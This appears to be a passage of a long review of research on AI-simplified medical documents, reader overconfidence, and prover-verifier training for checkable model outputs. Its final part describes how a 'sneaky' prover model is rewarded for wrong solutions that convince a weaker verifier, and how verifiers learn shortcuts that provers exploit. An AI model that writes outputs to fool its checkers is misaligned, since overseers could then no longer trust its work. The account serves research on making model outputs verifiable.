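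The two physicians who reviewed the same summary agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top rating for accuracy. If each had given that rating at random to 54% of the summaries, they would have agreed about half the time. They agreed 88% of the time on whether required elements such as the diagnoses and procedures were complete. Some of that agreement was inevitable because most elements were complete, but a question about a single item is also easier to settle than one about a whole document, which is a good reason to split the texts into claims before judging them.

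Working through a record in parts may also help a model simplify it. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025) had GPT-4o simplify 20 cardiology summaries, either whole or one segment at a time. Medical experts agreed that the result was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-summary method and 92% for the segment method. They agreed that it was correct in 85% and 80% of ratings, respectively, a small difference given only 60 ratings per method.

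The largest patient study of simplified breast imaging reports also began with a physician review. For *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026), Magni, Pavan and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 ten Italian reports in February 2024 and asked it to simplify each one "using 50 words". Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, then rated all ten results, knowing which version came from the AI model.

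In 21 of the 200 ratings (10.5%), a physician considered the AI version potentially misleading. Those ratings could all concern two of the ten reports or be spread across all ten, so we can't infer from them how many reports were misleading. The physicians found no major errors, such as a missing side or a wrong risk category. They rated the AI version at least "correct" 72% of the time and judged it better for patients than the radiologist's version 81% of the time, although they usually preferred the radiologist's version themselves.

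In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to simplify 250 consecutive MRI reports from late 2024. A perianal fistula is an abnormal channel between the bowel and the skin near the anus. At least two specialists checked each summary against its original and found discrepancies in 38 summaries (15.2%) and hallucinations in 29 (11.6%).

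Most of the hallucinations were wrong clock positions, which describe where a fistula lies around the anus. The researchers had told GPT-4o to use clock positions because patients found them helpful, but this added a detail to every summary that the model could get wrong. Some summaries also referred to active Crohn's disease in patients whose fistulas had another cause, and some left out unrelated findings such as hernias and pelvic lumps.

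The specialists thought that 2.4% of the cases could cause mild harm and that none could cause anything worse. They rated the potential harm as mild even when a summary put the fistula on the wrong side, partly because they assumed that clinicians would verify a summary before acting on it. Because the grades depend on that verification, they would not justify a hospital's decision to skip it.

Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. In 13 of those studies, the pooled rate of reports with any error was 7.2%. The rate for clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but only two studies contributed to that figure. Clinicians rated GPT-4's reports as more accurate than GPT-3.5's, at 4.77 and 4.09 out of 5.

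| Review | AI model | What the experts judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaretsky and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 50 discharge summaries, 100 reviews | 46% of reviews reported an inaccuracy and 18% a safety concern |
| Magni and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 (February 2024) | 10 breast imaging reports, 200 ratings | 10.5% of ratings were "potentially misleading" |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-4o (reports from late 2024) | 250 fistula MRI reports | 15.2% of summaries had discrepancies, and 2.4% could cause mild harm |
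| Alabed and colleagues | Mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (studies from 2022 to 2025) | Radiology reports in 13 studies | 7.2% of reports had an error |

These percentages can't be compared directly, because a long discharge summary offers more chances for error than a short imaging report and the reviewers answered different questions. The models are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But in 2026 tests, Belem and colleagues found that recent models changed the certainty of many radiology sentences, so there is still reason to check.

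Omissions also troubled doctors who used AI summaries themselves. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on summaries written for clinicians. The physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination replaced "moderate" with "severe" in the description of a narrowed heart valve, which could have changed the treatment.

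### What patients reported

Patients mostly prefer the simplified versions. Magni and colleagues asked 314 people at two Milan hospitals to compare AI versions with radiologists' reports, without telling them which was which. Most people judged several pairs. Across 2,965 evaluations, participants preferred the AI version 63.3% of the time. The preference was almost as strong for reports that strongly suggested cancer (62.4%) as for normal ones (64.8%).

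The patients rated simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy. They could not have rated accuracy, because the scans were of other people and the pairs came without an independent account of the findings. The 63.3% and the physicians' 10.5% therefore measure different things, and a high figure for one does not offset the other.

Anand and colleagues randomly assigned 61 patients to a simple or a complex fistula case. Each patient read both the original report and the AI summary, in random order and without labels. Patients rated the summaries more readable than the reports, by 1.19 points out of 5 in the simple case and 1.80 in the complex one, but almost equally trustworthy. Clinicians had reviewed the summaries before patients saw them, so the trial can't show whether patients would have trusted a faulty one less.

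*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. The researchers randomly gave 100 adults in a German hospital either a conventional report on a fictitious brain scan or GPT-4o's simplified version, which two radiologists had approved. The simplified version averaged 4.00 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 2.17 for the conventional report, and 4.03 for tone and trust, compared with 2.83. The trial used only one report and didn't test comprehension, so it shows how people felt about a good simplification but doesn't show how often GPT-4o produces one.

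In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 553 patients two original discharge summaries and two GPT-4 translations, chosen at random from a standard set. The average score on four multiple-choice comprehension questions rose from 1.9 with the originals to 3.1 with the translations, and the average reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158. Patients who usually struggle with health information gained the most.

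The gain is large, and it is more impressive because people also read faster. But 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, notes that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished. Black participants and people without a bachelor's degree were more likely to drop out, so the study may have lost many of the readers it was most meant to help. Kumar and colleagues also point out that patients read standard summaries instead of their own, so they couldn't check the text against what they knew about their own health.

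As with the consent forms, a comprehension test may not cover the facts that a simplifier dropped. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, asked 48 actors trained to play patients to read a hospital letter and GPT-4's plain version, in random order. Physicians had listed 72 points that patients needed to know for their safety. With the plain letters, the actors fully reported 45.7% of the tested points and missed 24.3% entirely. With the originals, they fully reported 38.5% and missed 34.8% entirely.

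GPT-4 had dropped five of the 72 points from its letters, and the main analysis excluded those five for both versions. Excluding them is fair when studying wording but a poor way to choose a letter for real patients, who would miss all five points. Holderried and colleagues also repeated the analysis with all 72 points and found the same overall pattern, so the benefit of the plain letters seems to have outweighed the harm from the omissions.

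*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026) likewise found that people understood a letter by GPT-4 better than a traditional one, in two studies with more than 1,100 people in total. It assigned people by whether their age was odd or even, which is weaker than true randomization. All these results show that patients can learn more from a plain letter. None of the studies planted errors and counted how many the patients rejected.

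### Automatic checks and shared tasks

Experts can't compare every letter with its note by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. They often test their systems in shared tasks, where several teams get the same texts and organizers score the results by the same rules. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes one that Ondov, Xia and colleagues ran in 2023 and 2024. Each year, teams rewrote 400 summaries of medical research with models including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Mistral.

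The organizers forbade teams to merge sentences, so that a reviewer could trace each plain sentence to its source. Experts then scored the sentences. In 2023, one system scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy, slightly above the human writers' average of 96.2. But accurate systems did not always write plainly. In 2024, the most accurate system scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity, while another scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity.

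Simplified texts can score in the nineties and still contain serious mistakes. The experts gave each sentence one of three marks, which the organizers converted to 0, 50 or 100. An average of 95 could mean that one sentence in ten was partly wrong, or one in twenty completely wrong. The average also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong publication date. Ondov and colleagues warn that even the best systems occasionally produced large and convincing hallucinations, which may be more dangerous if readers have come to trust a system that is usually right.

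The experts compared each rewrite with the research summary, not with medical consensus, so these scores also don't reflect errors carried over from the summary. That is sensible for a test of simplification, because a rewriter should not change what a study found without saying so.

Automatic scores are less reliable than the experts. Many count the words or phrases a rewrite shares with a human-written version. In 2023, the experts gave two systems identical accuracy scores, but one scored twice as high as the other on BLEU, a common measure of this kind. Even with four human versions of every text, such measures agreed poorly with expert judgments.

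The discharge letter shows why. Suppose the human version is "Take doxycycline once a day for 5 more days". The dangerous sentence "Take doxycycline twice a day for 5 more days" shares eight of the human version's nine words. "Swallow one doxycycline tablet each morning for the next five days" is correct but shares only three.

BERTScore, a more advanced measure that uses a language model to compare meanings instead of matching words, agreed better with the experts in Ondov and colleagues' study. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) used it as a main measure of accuracy and found that rewrites by Mistral Small 3 scored 0.91, the same as human ones. The scores suggest that the texts covered similar content, but they don't show how many texts contained a wrong number or lacked a warning, and nobody counted these errors.

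Other checkers estimate whether the source supports each statement in the rewrite, which is close to the second step of the audit. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (Chang, Huang and Chen, 2026) used two of them, AlignScore and SummaC, on models from 2023 and 2024. Giving Gemini 1.0 Pro five sample rewrites to imitate raised its SummaC score from 49.7 to 60.1, but also raised the reading level of its rewrites from grade 9.4 to 12.0. These harder texts may have been more faithful, or they may have scored higher only because their wording was closer to the original. If the second explanation is right, choosing models by this score would tend to favor the ones that simplify least.

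Such checkers also miss omissions, because they only test whether the note supports what the letter says. A letter that said only "You had pneumonia" would pass. To find omissions, the checker has to look for each of the note's claims in the letter, then decide which of the missing ones matter for the particular patient. Here, the letter can leave out which side the pneumonia was on, but it has to mention the repeat scan.

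A language model can attempt both checks and explain its verdict. Park and colleagues found that AI models were worst at noticing omissions, but those models did not have the complete text to compare against. A checker with both texts has an easier task. A hospital should test the model on letters with planted errors of each kind, including omissions, before relying on it.

### Who signs off

Alabed and colleagues consider radiologists best placed to check the technical accuracy of a simplified scan report, and the doctors who ordered the scan best placed to explain what it means for the patient. They also warn that checking every report may be impractical in most departments. None of the 38 studies in their review tested simplification in routine care. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes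 two planned randomized trials that would come closer to routine care, in which neurosurgery patients receive a medically checked translation before they meet the doctor.

Checking also takes time, and patients often want their results before an appointment. A hospital could shorten the wait by having software match the claims and list every addition, change and omission. A clinician would then grade the listed errors and read the original lines on drugs, doses, sides of the body, new findings and follow-up, where an error the software missed could do the most harm. For the pneumonia letter, this would take a few minutes and should restore the repeat scan.

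The clinician's signature does not correct the wrong dose of ramipril. The letter should therefore ask the woman, "Our records show that you were taking 10 mg of ramipril. Is that what it says on your box?" If she says her tablets are 5 mg, the hospital has to correct the note as well as the letter, because her GP will use the note to decide what dose to restart.

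## Testing for false confidence

The woman with pneumonia can correct the dose of ramipril only if she compares the letter with her medicine box. If the letter is so easy to read that she feels sure of it, she may not check. Readers have false confidence when they are surer of their judgments than their accuracy justifies, so testers have to measure both confidence and accuracy.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

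Testers can reuse the right and wrong claims from a test of error detection. For each claim, they ask the reader three questions. Is the claim right or wrong? How likely is it that your answer is correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100%? Would you ask an expert before acting on the claim? The last question is separate because someone can feel fairly sure and still want to check.

Suppose readers make 200 judgments about an original text and 200 about a simplified one. Half of the claims they judge are wrong, and they choose one of three confidence levels for each judgment.

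| Reader's confidence | Original: judgments | Original: correct | Simplified: judgments | Simplified: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 52 (52%) | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 70% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 60 | 38 (63%) |
| 90% | 40 | 36 (90%) | 120 | 85 (71%) |
| All | 200 | 130 (65%) | 200 | 134 (67%) |

Readers of the original are well calibrated, with an average confidence of 64% and an accuracy of 65%. With the simplified text, accuracy rises to 67% but average confidence rises to 80%, so readers are overconfident by 13 points. They also make 35 mistakes while feeling 90% sure, compared with four by readers of the original.

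Asking readers whether they would consult an expert can show that a simplified text leaves more mistakes unchecked, even when its readers make fewer. Readers of the original made 70 mistakes. If they would have asked an expert about 48 of them, 22 would go unchecked. Readers of the simplified text made 66, but if they would have asked about only 24, then 42 would go unchecked.

Higher confidence would do no harm if readers of the simplified text were right 80% of the time. It could even help, because a patient who is sure her tablets are 5 mg is more likely to phone the hospital about a letter that lists them as 10 mg.

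Most studies of simplified text measure readers' confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings can show that confidence rose, but they can't show by themselves that it was too high, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers.

### The easiness effect

Psychologists have found that non-experts who read an easy text about science often agree with it more, trust their own judgment more and feel less need for an expert than people who read a harder text making the same claim. They call this the easiness effect. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reported it in two experiments. Participants read arguments for invented medical claims, which they couldn't have known about beforehand. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words.

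The same research group later used real articles. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes how 73 people in Germany advised an imaginary friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They agreed more with claims from the mainstream press than with those from publications for experts. After reading the press articles, they were also more confident and less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. The press articles probably left out detail as well as jargon, so plainer words may not be the only cause.

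Readers often already have opinions about a topic. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students who firmly believed that people are causing climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activities (methane emissions and deforestation) and two to natural causes (the sun's activity and the earth's orbit). One text of each kind explained its claim in everyday words, and the other used technical terms and abbreviations. The claim itself was always easy to understand.

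The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| Text | Agreement before reading | Agreement after reading | Trust in own judgment | Wish to consult an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches belief, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | 4.56 | 3.88 |
| Matches belief, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | 3.51 | 4.86 |
| Contradicts belief, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 4.67 |
| Contradicts belief, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 4.40 |

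When a text matched their beliefs, students trusted their own judgment more after the easy version and wanted expert advice less, each by about one point. When a text contradicted their beliefs, its difficulty did not significantly affect either rating. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that the conflict reminded students how little they knew about the subject.

They reach the same conclusion about agreement, but on weaker evidence. The ratings differed slightly before reading, so the better comparison is how much they changed. Relative to the difficult texts, the easy ones raised agreement by 0.56 points when they matched students' beliefs and by 0.46 points when they contradicted them. The two increases are nearly equal, and the second was in agreement with false claims.

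For the texts that matched students' beliefs, the gap also came mainly from the difficult version, which lowered agreement by half a point, while the easy version hardly changed agreement. So easy wording may have worked more by removing a reason for doubt than by persuading students.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, looked for the easiness effect in short cartoons about psychological research. They showed 179 students from other subjects four videos each. For one group, the narrator read plain-language summaries over simple pictures. For the other, the narrator read the scientific abstracts of the same studies over more complicated pictures, including some about statistics.

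Students who saw the plain videos rated them more trustworthy (5.16 vs. 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to judge whether the study was right (3.52 vs. 3.11). But they were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information (3.14 vs. 2.92), and they were just as interested in seeing the full paper. Even with the plain videos, average confidence stayed below the middle of the scale, so most of these students can't have felt like experts.

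Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it. The video made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. Salzmann and colleagues also review earlier attempts to weaken the effect, in which telling readers that a topic was complex or disputed, or that the source was unreliable, reduced at most some parts of it.

In one of those earlier studies, the texts made false but plausible claims, and some carried a label saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The labels made people more sceptical, but easy texts were more persuasive than difficult ones with or without a label. This study comes closer to testing error detection than the other experiments, because everyone who agreed was accepting a false claim. But it included no true claims for comparison, so it can't show whether easy wording makes readers worse at telling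 true claims from false ones or only makes them more willing to accept claims in general, as explanations did for the AI judges.

In the largest of these experiments, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) had 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked how far they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon produced none of the expected signs of overconfidence, but it did make the author seem more honest and better-intentioned.

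Fick and colleagues used new material instead of exactly repeating an earlier experiment, so the effect may depend on the topic or on how the difficult version is written. For example, replacing a few technical terms in an otherwise readable text is a smaller change than filling a paragraph with them. But the study had many participants, so its result is a good reason not to assume that every plain text makes readers overconfident.

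### Why ease might feel like the ability to judge

One explanation is that readers confuse the difficulty of a text with the difficulty of its subject. They easily understand a page about blood pressure, conclude that blood pressure is simple, and feel qualified to judge whether the page is right. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers behind the study of press articles, who suggest that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

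Another explanation is that sentences people can read quickly seem more familiar, and people take that familiarity as a sign of truth. Confident phrasing, which made people report fewer errors in AI explanations, might add to this effect.

Fick and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Ease of reading helped explain how credible people found the author, but people's judgments of their own understanding did not. The students in the climate experiment also had to explain their verdicts. When the text was difficult, about a third mentioned how hard it was, but when it was easy, only 7% to 14% mentioned how clear it was. They may not have noticed that clarity affected them, though people may just be more likely to mention a problem than the lack of one.

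Readers who find an explanation easy are sometimes right to think they can judge it. A patient, for example, can check a statement about which knee the surgeon replaced. False confidence is more likely when judging a claim requires knowledge that neither the reader nor the text can supply. Testers should include both kinds of claim and report the results separately.

### When readers rate AI summaries highly but understand less

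Readers can also misjudge how well they have understood a text. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared plain-language summaries of 50 medical studies written by people with summaries written by GPT-4. The study recruited 150 people online who had no medical training. They rated the summaries for qualities such as simplicity and coherence and answered three multiple-choice questions about each study.

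Participants rated the human and AI summaries about equally, except that one type of AI summary scored lower for useful background information. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, even though the AI summaries scored as easier to read on readability formulas. The amount they could recall did not differ significantly between the two.

Participants' opinions of their own knowledge were a poor guide too. People who called themselves experts on a topic got at least two of the three questions right only about a fifth of the time, compared with 53% for people who had never come across the topic. Some of the supposed experts may have been clicking through carelessly to get paid, and the main comparison also included responses from people who had failed an attention check. Guo and colleagues did not ask how confident readers were, so their results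 show that ratings can miss a difference in comprehension, but not that the AI summaries caused overconfidence.

The results of an earlier study, *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), favoured AI summaries. In it, 250 people read short descriptions of research from the journal *PNAS*, some written by the scientists themselves and some by GPT-4. People said they understood the AI versions better, and they also summarized the research more accurately after reading them, as scored by two AI models. The AI versions had no significant advantage on a multiple-choice question.

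The two studies probably disagree because the human texts were so different. Guo and colleagues used summaries written for the public. *PNAS* asks scientists to write for an educated scientist from another field, and Markowitz chose pairs in which the AI version used many more common words. An AI rewrite can easily be clearer than a specialist's dense paragraph without being clearer than a good lay summary.

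Markowitz also found mixed evidence on whether simple writing increases trust. In an experiment with five pairs of texts, readers rated authors as more credible and trustworthy when the text was simple. With 20 pairs, neither difference was significant.

### Personalized summaries

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and let readers ask questions first. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other studies, they each asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation.

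The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones. Scores went up for 27 people and down for 13. Readers also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including clarity and accuracy. But there was almost no correlation between people's ratings and their comprehension scores.

Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice with the questions may explain part of the improvement. Chan and colleagues chose this order because they thought people might learn skills from the chatbot that would help them with the expert summaries. They found no steady improvement within either set of three, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Readers may also have learned something from talking to the chatbot. A fairer comparison would let everyone talk to the chatbot, then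 randomly give half of them the expert summary and half the personalized one.

Personalizing a summary can also introduce errors. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave five models details about each reader, such as education and health knowledge, and checked the explanations the models added. When GPT-5.2 had these details, 51% of the claims in its explanations had support in five excerpts from the medical literature, down from 64% without them. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, since five excerpts can't cover everything. But readers are unlikely to spot the false ones in a summary that seems to suit them.

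Chan and colleagues also looked for summaries that introduced or strengthened prejudiced ideas about groups of people. These were most common when a model received the reader's details as a personal story. In that format, 6.5% of the summaries from a small Qwen model had this problem, and none of those from GPT-5.2 did.

### The radiology survey

In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025), four patient volunteers read 30 radiology reports on brain, neck and spine scans, along with summaries that ChatGPT had written in October 2023. The volunteers were confident that they understood the original report in 26% of survey responses and the summary in 98%.

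Four neuroradiologists compared the summaries with the reports. In 83% of responses, they said the summary represented the report very or extremely well. In 18%, they said it played down an important finding, and in 5%, that it left out relevant information. They found nothing invented.

These figures alone don't prove that the patients were overconfident. If most of the summaries were faithful and clear, patients had good reason to feel more confident. The 98% and the 83% also measure different things, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. A patient can be right to feel sure they understood a summary, even if the summary misrepresents the scan.

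One survey question does help test for false confidence. It asked patients to write down what they thought was the radiologist's main point, and the researchers compared their answers with the radiologists' own. The answers matched 60% of the time for the original reports and 74% for the summaries. Understanding improved by 14 percentage points, while the share of confident responses rose by 72 percentage points.

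Patients seem to have been underconfident with the original reports, since they often identified the main point but seldom felt sure they had understood. With the summaries, about a quarter of their answers missed the main point. Patients lacked confidence in only two responses, so they must have thought they understood in nearly all the cases where they missed it.

That looks like overconfidence, but the evidence is weak. All the responses came from four people aged 55 or older. They also read the summary after the original, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice. And a scan can show several important things, so a patient who picks a different one than the radiologist did may still have understood the report.

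### Whether harder text makes readers more careful

Easy text may make readers too sure of themselves, but leaving in jargon as a warning could lead them to reject right claims along with wrong ones, because the text is hard to read. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), an experiment with 650 people, found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process. Readers given jargon resisted persuasion more, saw more risk and supported the technologies less.

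Jargon can also make a bad explanation look better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, and people found these more satisfying when they contained jargon. One said that certain sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can result in light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide", which told most readers nothing they could use.

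People could tell that something was missing from the circular explanations when they contained no jargon. When jargon was included, people seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar terms supplied what was missing. Even invented words such as "drylotic" had this effect.

When technical terms replaced ordinary words, satisfaction rose by 0.40 points for circular explanations but fell by 0.39 points for complete ones, which described each step between the cause and the result. Jargon therefore made it harder to tell a good explanation from an empty one. The fall fits the easiness effect, since experiments on that effect also put jargon into arguments that made sense without it.

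Cruz and Lombrozo measured satisfaction, not whether people rejected false claims. Still, their results give writers little reason to keep a text difficult, because a difficult text may make readers doubt a sound explanation and trust one that explains nothing.

### Showing readers what they don't know

Cruz and Lombrozo found two better ways to reduce misplaced satisfaction. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question that required the complete explanation. In another, they had to write their own explanation. After either task, people found circular explanations with jargon less satisfying. Writing an explanation slightly raised ratings of circular explanations without jargon, so it did not make people harsher about everything.

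Nobody has tested this method on patient letters, but a hospital could easily try it. The letter about pneumonia tells the woman that the doctors stopped her ramipril, and she may feel she fully understands this. A nurse could ask, "When can you start taking it again?" The letter doesn't say, so she would have to guess or admit she doesn't know, and either answer would give the nurse a chance to tell her to wait until she has seen her GP.

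The nurse has to take the questions from the original note. If they came from the simplified version, the woman could answer all of them and go home even surer that she knew everything she needed. A question such as "Do you need any more scans?" would bring up the lung scan appointment that the simplified version left out.

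## Training a model to explain itself to a weaker checker

A developer whose model explains things to millions of people can't question every reader about what they understood, but can choose what the model's training rewards. Researchers have tried rewarding correct answers, readable text, a rater's approval, and acceptance by a checker trained on wrong solutions.

These rewards can favour very different explanations. Suppose a model writes two solutions to the bathroom floor problem, where the correct answer is 50 square feet. One is short and clear but makes the mistake about tile size and arrives at 100. The other arrives at 50 after a page of muddled working that hardly anyone could follow.

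| What training rewards | Clear solution, wrong answer | Muddled solution, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | Low reward | High reward |
| Readable text | High reward | Low reward |
| A rater's approval | High reward if the rater misses the slip | Low reward if the rater can't follow it |
| Passing a checker trained on wrong solutions | Low reward | Low reward if the checker can't follow it |

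Only the last reward discourages both solutions. Like the first, it requires practice problems whose answers the developer already knows.

### Correct answers that people can't check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school maths, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

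Seventy-five people judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell right from wrong among solutions the model wrote before the training. With solutions written afterwards, they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where a reader's check matters most.

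Some newer models may have the same problem. Training for reasoning models mainly rewards correct final answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 records of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave much smaller models the first part of each record to see whether those models could finish the problem.

The more accurate models tended to help the smaller ones slightly less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh of 12 for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first for helpfulness with an accuracy of 70%.

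This ranking covers only problems that all the large models had solved, so it measures how well a record leads a weaker reader to a right answer, not how well it helps that reader detect errors. In a separate test, the more helpful records were somewhat easier for small models to verify in maths and logic, but the link was weaker for questions that depended on facts.

### Completeness and soundness

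To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each one is. The verifier is a weaker reader because, under the game's assumptions, it could not have solved the problems without the prover.

Solutions are perfectly checkable if they meet two conditions. Completeness means the prover always gives a right answer and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one that a model as capable as the prover wrote to fool it. In signal detection terms, completeness requires a hit rate of 1 and soundness requires a false acceptance rate of 0.

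A verifier that has seen only unintentional mistakes may learn a shortcut, such as giving high scores to tidy layouts. A prover could then earn high scores with wrong solutions that are neatly laid out. An adversarial prover writes wrong solutions that exploit the shortcut, which gives the next verifier examples to learn from.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the game reaches an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. In this version, the verifier moves first and the prover always finds the best response. Real models don't satisfy these assumptions, so training them can only try to get close.

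### What happens in a round of training

Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier practises on solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
2. The prover practises on different problems in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns them for wrong solutions that do.
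3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's practice material. They then return both models to their starting state and begin the next round, so only the practice material changes.

A solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. This table uses invented scores for four solutions to the bathroom problem.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
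|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets less reward for a right solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that does convince it. This departs from the theory, under which any right solution should get more reward here than any wrong one.

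The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

With the reward in the table, the sneaky role needed more training in each successive round before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful role's right ones. Separately trained adversaries also took longer to fool later verifiers. Both results suggest that the verifiers were becoming sounder, at least against the attacks the researchers tried.

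### Whether people could check the solutions

The 75 people also judged solutions from the helpful role, again with 45 seconds for each. Their accuracy and speed improved as the rounds went on. By the end they judged the solutions about as well as they had judged solutions from before the training, although the model had become much better at maths.

The test balanced right and wrong solutions, so people could have gained little by accepting more of them. The result is good evidence that training a model against a small one can help people tell right solutions from wrong ones. It is based on 15,983 judgments, after the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

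The test covers only one kind of problem. The researchers also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the model's solutions to them were all right or all wrong. The wrong solutions in the test were honest mistakes the model made in its helpful role, so the result doesn't show how well people resist solutions written to fool them.

The only human evidence that the sneaky role's solutions became harder to judge comes from an earlier pilot study, which the researchers themselves describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged these solutions with a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had not become harder to judge. If they were getting better with practice, the real increase in difficulty could be larger than the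 drop in accuracy suggests.

The paper's summary reports this drop alongside the improvement on helpful solutions but doesn't mention that the two results come from different studies. The flaw does not affect the main study.

### How much weaker the checker should be

The training worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote weak, rambling solutions. The researchers suggest that a model that small may be unable to check the work.

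When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. A prover of the same size may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. The human ratings for this condition come from the flawed pilot. The researchers say that better training settings might have fixed the problems at both extremes.

These ratios compare one model with another, so a developer can't use them to decide how large a verifier should be to stand in for a patient or a taxpayer. The developer would have to test several sizes on real readers.

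A verifier that has resisted every attack so far may still fail against the next one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can check accurately on average and still make systematic mistakes that a prover could exploit. They look instead for checks with a known chance of missing an error, whatever the prover does.

One such check tests whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Each run uses random numbers and misses a wrong result at most half the time, so five runs all miss it at most once in 32. But people make mistakes, and if someone running the check wrongly fails a correct result in one run out of 20, that result has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Developers train verifiers because most explanations have no check of this kind.

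### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee report about 60% accuracy for the model trained to write checkable solutions and about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a 20-point gap called the legibility tax.

Whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors readers catch. Suppose they catch 80% of the mistakes in checkable solutions but only 40% of those in muddled ones. Out of 100 checkable solutions, 40 are wrong and readers miss 8. Out of 100 muddled ones, 20 are wrong and readers miss 12. The checkable model leaves fewer hidden mistakes but solves 20 fewer problems, which may be acceptable for drug doses but not for crossword clues.

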